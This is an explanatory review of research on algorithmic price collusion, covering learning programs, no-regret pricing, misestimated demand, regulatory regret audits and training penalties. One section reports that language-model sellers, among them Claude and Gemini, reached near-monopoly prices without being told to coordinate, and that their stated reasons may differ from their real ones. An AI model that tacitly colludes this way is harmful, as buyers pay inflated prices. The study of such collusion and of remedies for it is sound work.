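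*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* describes the first two tests and a third, all run on programs that each controlled one of four power stations. Each program received data on its own output and profit and the price of power at each location, but not on its rivals' offers. The researchers simulated 18 markets and chose three for testing, partly because a station in each could gain in the short run by changing its offer.

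They first made one station submit the offer that would earn it the most immediately, given its rivals' latest offers. In two markets, both with low demand, rivals lowered their offers in response, which reduced the deviating station's profit, and later raised them again. In the third market, rivals barely reacted and the station kept its gain.

The researchers then retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits. The punishment disappeared in both low-demand markets, but the stations' offers did not consistently fall. In a separate test, the researchers let the stations take turns switching to their most profitable offer. In the same two markets, the first to switch gained initially, but profits later fell, generally below what the stations had been earning.

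The programs had therefore learned to punish, but prices could have stayed well above cost without punishment, because buyers in the simulation needed a fixed amount of power and limited transmission lines protected some stations from competition. During training, the part of the software that evaluated each program's choices could also use information about the whole market, an advantage that rival companies would not have. The study is therefore weak evidence that fully separate programs would learn to punish each other.

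### High prices without threats

High prices can also arise when a seller uses a no-regret program, which economists would normally expect to compete. A seller's regret is the extra profit it could have made by charging the best single price in every round, given the prices its rivals actually charged. A no-regret program's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever its rivals do.

Two sellers that collude on the price of the same good have high regret, because each could have almost doubled its profit by slightly undercutting the other. This measure of regret is designed to leave out the retaliation that would have followed.

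*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2025) showed that prices can remain high even if one of two sellers uses a no-regret program. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) uses a random pricing rule that helps explain why.

Suppose two sellers have no costs and buyers will pay up to 1. Seller 2 draws its price at random each round, so that the chance of its price being at least p is c/p for any p between c and 1. If seller 1 charges p, it earns p × c/p = c on average, whatever p is. It has nothing to gain by charging less, and a slight tilt in seller 2's odds is enough to make its program settle just below 1. Buyers then pay an average of

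c(1 + ln(1/c)).

Seller 1 receives c of this and seller 2 receives the rest, c ln(1/c). Seller 2 earns the most when c = 1/e, or about 0.37. The average price is then 0.74 and each seller earns 0.37.

Seller 2's prices do not depend on what seller 1 does, so seller 2 makes no threat. It does pass up an immediate gain, since it could earn almost 1 by undercutting seller 1 in every round. If seller 2 undercut in this way, seller 1's program would learn to charge less too. Seller 1 would only be pursuing its own immediate profit, although its lower prices would resemble retaliation.

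Simpler software can produce high prices by misestimating demand. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study sellers that fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, ignoring their rivals' prices, and then charge the price that looks most profitable.

Two sellers each sell 2.5 − p + 0.4q units, where p is the seller's own price and q is its rival's. The one-shot equilibrium price is 1.56, and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.08. If the two prices have always moved together, a seller that raised its price by 1 lost only 0.6 units, because its rival's equal increase added 0.4 units to its sales. The seller therefore underestimates how much buyers respond to price. It estimates its sales as 2.5 − 0.6p and charges 2.08.

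The sellers in the model start by setting independent random prices, and their prices begin to move together only as they update their estimates. Baek and colleagues prove that prices end above the one-shot equilibrium if the sellers' starting prices are similar enough and on the same side of it. If all the sellers start around the same average price, below the one-shot equilibrium, prices can climb to the monopoly level. Simulations based on the Boston rental market also produced high prices.

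Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, find that similar sellers' prices converge to the competitive level if the sellers keep experimenting with independent price changes, because the sellers eventually learn from their data how buyers respond to their own prices. If the experiments shrink over time, prices can settle almost anywhere. In three simulated markets with the same settings, one pair of sellers ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between.

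Wu and Zeevi also find that sellers who track their rivals' prices earn more than those who ignore them, and that prices become competitive if every seller tracks them. Tracking is easy on an online platform, so the estimation error seems more likely in markets where rivals' prices are hard to see. An operator that hid prices to prevent retaliation could therefore increase the risk of this error.

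### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs take a long time to learn. Johnson and colleagues' programs needed 500,000 periods before they almost stopped experimenting, which would take nearly five years if prices changed every five minutes. Language models can price sensibly from the start. Sara Fish and others found in 2024 that pairs of sellers run by GPT-4 reached high prices within a few dozen periods.

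Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether this still happens with four sellers and different models. Each seller used one of four cheap models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the lowest level.

Lee prompted each model to maximise its long-run profit, without mentioning coordination or undercutting. The models could not communicate with each other and had no access to the demand formula. Each received the four prices from the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profits, and short notes it had written for itself. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each of 11 combinations of models.

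The one-shot equilibrium price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table gives results from the last 50 rounds for eight of the combinations. The third column shows how far profits had risen from the one-shot equilibrium (0%) towards full collusion (100%).

| Sellers | Average price | Share of collusive gain | Markets near monopoly profit | Markets with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
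| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

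The GPT sellers earned little because most of their prices drifted so high that buyers left the market. Prices were also too high in four of the all-Gemini markets, where they stayed at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini seller opened. Each seller in those markets earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, although the models' output described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

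Once prices had settled, the Gemini and Claude sellers rarely punished undercutting. After round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own prices in the next round 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time, down from about half the time for both in the first 30 rounds. Many markets stayed near the monopoly price, even though a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged the monopoly price would have raised its profit by about 70% in that round.

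This pattern fits poor learning better than the theory of retaliation, but it does not rule out retaliation. Lee counted any new price gap of at least one cent as an undercut, and the sellers may have ignored small cuts but been ready to punish large ones. DeepSeek's notes mentioned a price war in 53% of rounds and Gemini's in 26%, so the prospect of one may have discouraged price cuts. But Lee points out that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

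Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. Markets with one seller of each kind came close to competitive pricing, but pairing Gemini with Claude produced the most collusive profits of all. Gemini sellers tended to keep the market price high while earning less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers that priced just below them. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, only the market with one seller of each kind differed from single-model markets by a statistically significant amount. Larger models or a different prompt could change the results.

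### Auction formats and noisier information

An auctioneer can change the auction format. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. According to Sivachandran and Paleja, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found that switching to a second-price format disrupted collusion between Q-learning bidders in simulated advertising auctions.

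Suppose an advertising slot is worth 1 to each of two bidders, and one of them bids 0.2. In a first-price auction, the other bidder does best by bidding only slightly more, so two programs can learn to keep their bids low. In a second-price auction, the other bidder pays 0.2 whether it bids 0.3 or 1, so it saves nothing by bidding low.

However, second-price auctions, like open ascending auctions, make it easier for bidders who plan ahead to take turns winning. The bidder whose turn it is can bid 1 and still pay nothing if the other stays out, and the other would gain nothing by outbidding it. An auctioneer should therefore prefer the second-price format if bids are low because the bidders learn poorly, but not if the bidders have learned to take turns.

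An operator could also make it harder for programs to observe what their rivals do. Calvano and his co-authors found in 2021 that noisy information modestly weakened collusion between Q-learning programs but did not eliminate it. Sivachandran and Paleja found a similar result with programs that choose quantities. This remedy is of little use on a shopping site, where buyers need accurate prices and rivals can read them too.

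### Audits for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose that regulators test whether a seller's program has low regret, using records of the prices it set and the sales it made. Regulators would not need to read the program's code or prove an agreement. A seller can pass regardless of what its rivals do, because suitable no-regret programs already exist.

The basic measure of regret can miss collusion when sellers have private information. In an example from the proposal, the competitive prices are 0.50 for seller 1 and 0.55 for seller 2, but seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned seller 1 more, so its regret is zero even though it is colluding on the other buyers.

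The audit therefore uses swap regret, which measures how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each of its prices with another one. Seller 1 fails because it would have earned more if it had charged 0.60 every time it actually charged 0.66. A program that sustains high prices through poor learning can fail for the same reason, so the regulator does not need to know which explanation is right.

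The audit's main weakness is that the regulator may not know the seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues resolve this uncertainty in the seller's favor by using whichever plausible cost makes its regret lowest. For example, if the two earlier sellers, which each sell 2.5 − p + 0.4q units at no cost, charge the monopoly price of 2.08, their prices match those of competing sellers with a cost of 0.83 per unit. They would pass unless the regulator could rule out a cost that high. Platforms that supply pricing software could partly solve this problem by requiring sellers to enter their costs and checking prices against those figures.

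The audit also needs a lot of data, and programs must sometimes try each price at random to show what that price would have earned. Suppose there are ten possible prices, and the program tries each at least 5% of the time. The formula Hartline gives then requires about 20 million price decisions, ignoring constant factors, to distinguish regret of a tenth of the maximum price from twice that amount with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, so real audits might need far fewer. Halving the regret the audit can detect quadruples the data required.

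A platform could make the audit a condition of selling on its site. A regulator would probably need a new law to require it, at least in the United States, where price-fixing is illegal only if firms have agreed to it.

Such a law could conflict with rules that forbid programs to exchange useful information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) make this objection to laws enacted in California and New York, and to several proposals, in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They prove that, in some games, programs with no swap regret inevitably learn something valuable from each other's behaviour. But they constructed these games for the proof, and they cite research in which some learning programs converge to the one-shot equilibrium in ordinary pricing games, so the conflict may be less common in practice.

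### A penalty for reacting to price cuts

Sivachandran and Paleja propose changing how programs learn by reducing a program's reward if it prices differently after a rival's price cut than it does otherwise. The penalty grows with the difference. For example, if a program charges the high price 90% of the time when its rival cooperates and 20% of the time after a cut, the difference is 0.7. With a penalty strength of 0.2, its reward falls by 0.14 each period.

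With two sellers, a strong enough penalty provably removes every equilibrium of the penal-code type in which sellers actually punish. Both programs could still settle on always charging the monopoly price, so the method also gives each program invented experiences in which it cuts its price and its rival does not retaliate.

With two sellers, combining the penalty with the invented experiences reduced the programs' collusive profits from 88% of the possible gain to almost zero. The penalty alone reduced them only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly reduced them at all. With three sellers, which the proof does not cover, a similar reduction required a stronger penalty.

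Sivachandran and Paleja also trained programs under the two forms of price-directed prominence and then tested them in an ordinary market. They kept only 7% of the collusive gain after training with the simple rule and 4% after training with the dynamic one. Some of a rule's benefit may therefore last after the platform removes it, at least until the programs learn again.

The penalty could discourage legitimate competition. If a rival's costs fall and it cuts its price, a seller should usually cut its own price somewhat, but the penalty makes the seller's program less likely to do so. Sellers also have no reason to adopt a method that lowers their profits. Pricing software developers could build in the penalty, but a regulator would probably have to require it and then check how they trained their programs.

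### One seller that does not collude

A remedy may not need to cover every seller. Collina and colleagues consider N sellers with no costs that sustain a price of 1 in a long repeated game. If one seller, earning no more than the others, switches to a no-regret strategy while the others keep their strategies, the average price falls to at most about (1 + ln N)/N.

The proof has three steps:

1. The sellers share a total profit of at most 1, so the one that earns least gets at most 1/N. The original strategies are an equilibrium, so this seller cannot earn more than that by switching.
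2. After it switches, it has no regret, so no fixed price p would have earned it more than 1/N. The chance that all the others charge more than p is therefore at most 1/(Np).
3. Adding up these chances for every p from 0 to 1 limits the average of the others' lowest price to (1 + ln N)/N. Buyers pay no more than that.

The limit is about twice as high if the seller that switches was earning the median profit or less. If several sellers switch, the price falls much faster. With M of them, it is at most about M/e^(M−1), whatever the others do.

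| Number of sellers | Highest average price after one switches | Highest average price if all have no regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.001 |

The result for one seller assumes that the seller who switches is not the most profitable one, and that the others do not move to a new equilibrium that accounts for the no-regret seller. If either assumption fails, the price can stay close to 1. In the first case, this is because the others may have threatened the most profitable seller less than they threatened each other. In the second, they may let the no-regret seller earn more than it did before, so the first step of the proof fails.

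A regulator could still use the result to decide whom to audit. Collina and colleagues suggest that it may help to audit the less profitable sellers as well as the most profitable ones. A platform could also run a no-regret seller of its own, but the other sellers would probably notice and adapt.

### When coordination lowers prices

Programs that coordinate do not always harm buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studies sellers whose programs set both a price and a bid for an advertisement at the top of the search results. Many buyers look only at the first few products because searching takes effort. If the sellers compete, these advertisements become valuable, so they bid heavily for them, and the cost raises prices.

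In simulations with high search costs, two Q-learning programs learned to bid less for advertisements. The savings made it profitable for them to charge less than they would have in competition, which also increased sales. The platform lost advertising revenue but could gain more from its commission on the extra sales. The platform did better by adjusting the commission than by raising the minimum advertising bid, which encouraged the programs to bid even less.

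Zhao and Berman found a pattern consistent with this in Amazon data on 2 million products. Prices were lower for products where both search costs and the use of pricing software appeared to be high. But they inferred software use from how sellers' prices moved together, and prices can also move together when sellers face the same changes in costs. The simulation is clearer evidence of the mechanism than the Amazon data. It means that if an operator's rule breaks up all coordination between programs, prices could sometimes rise.

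### What would settle the dispute

Researchers should put the same programs through all three tests: force a large price cut, retrain the programs without memory or foresight, and give them data on what other prices would have earned. They should compare each rival's response to the forced cut with its most profitable price at that moment, since a competing seller would also cut its price somewhat. They should also pair programs that have not trained together, because a threat cannot deter a program that has had no chance to learn about it.

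These experiments leave open what happens in real markets. Stephanie Assad and others studied local pairs of German petrol stations and found that profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, but margins could also have risen because both programs made matching errors in estimating demand.

To help tell whether punishment or misjudged demand keeps prices high, a software company could withhold rivals' past prices from its pricing program in randomly chosen local markets. If punishment is the cause, prices in those markets should fall once the programs have had time to relearn. If the sellers' programs are misjudging demand, prices should stay high or even rise.
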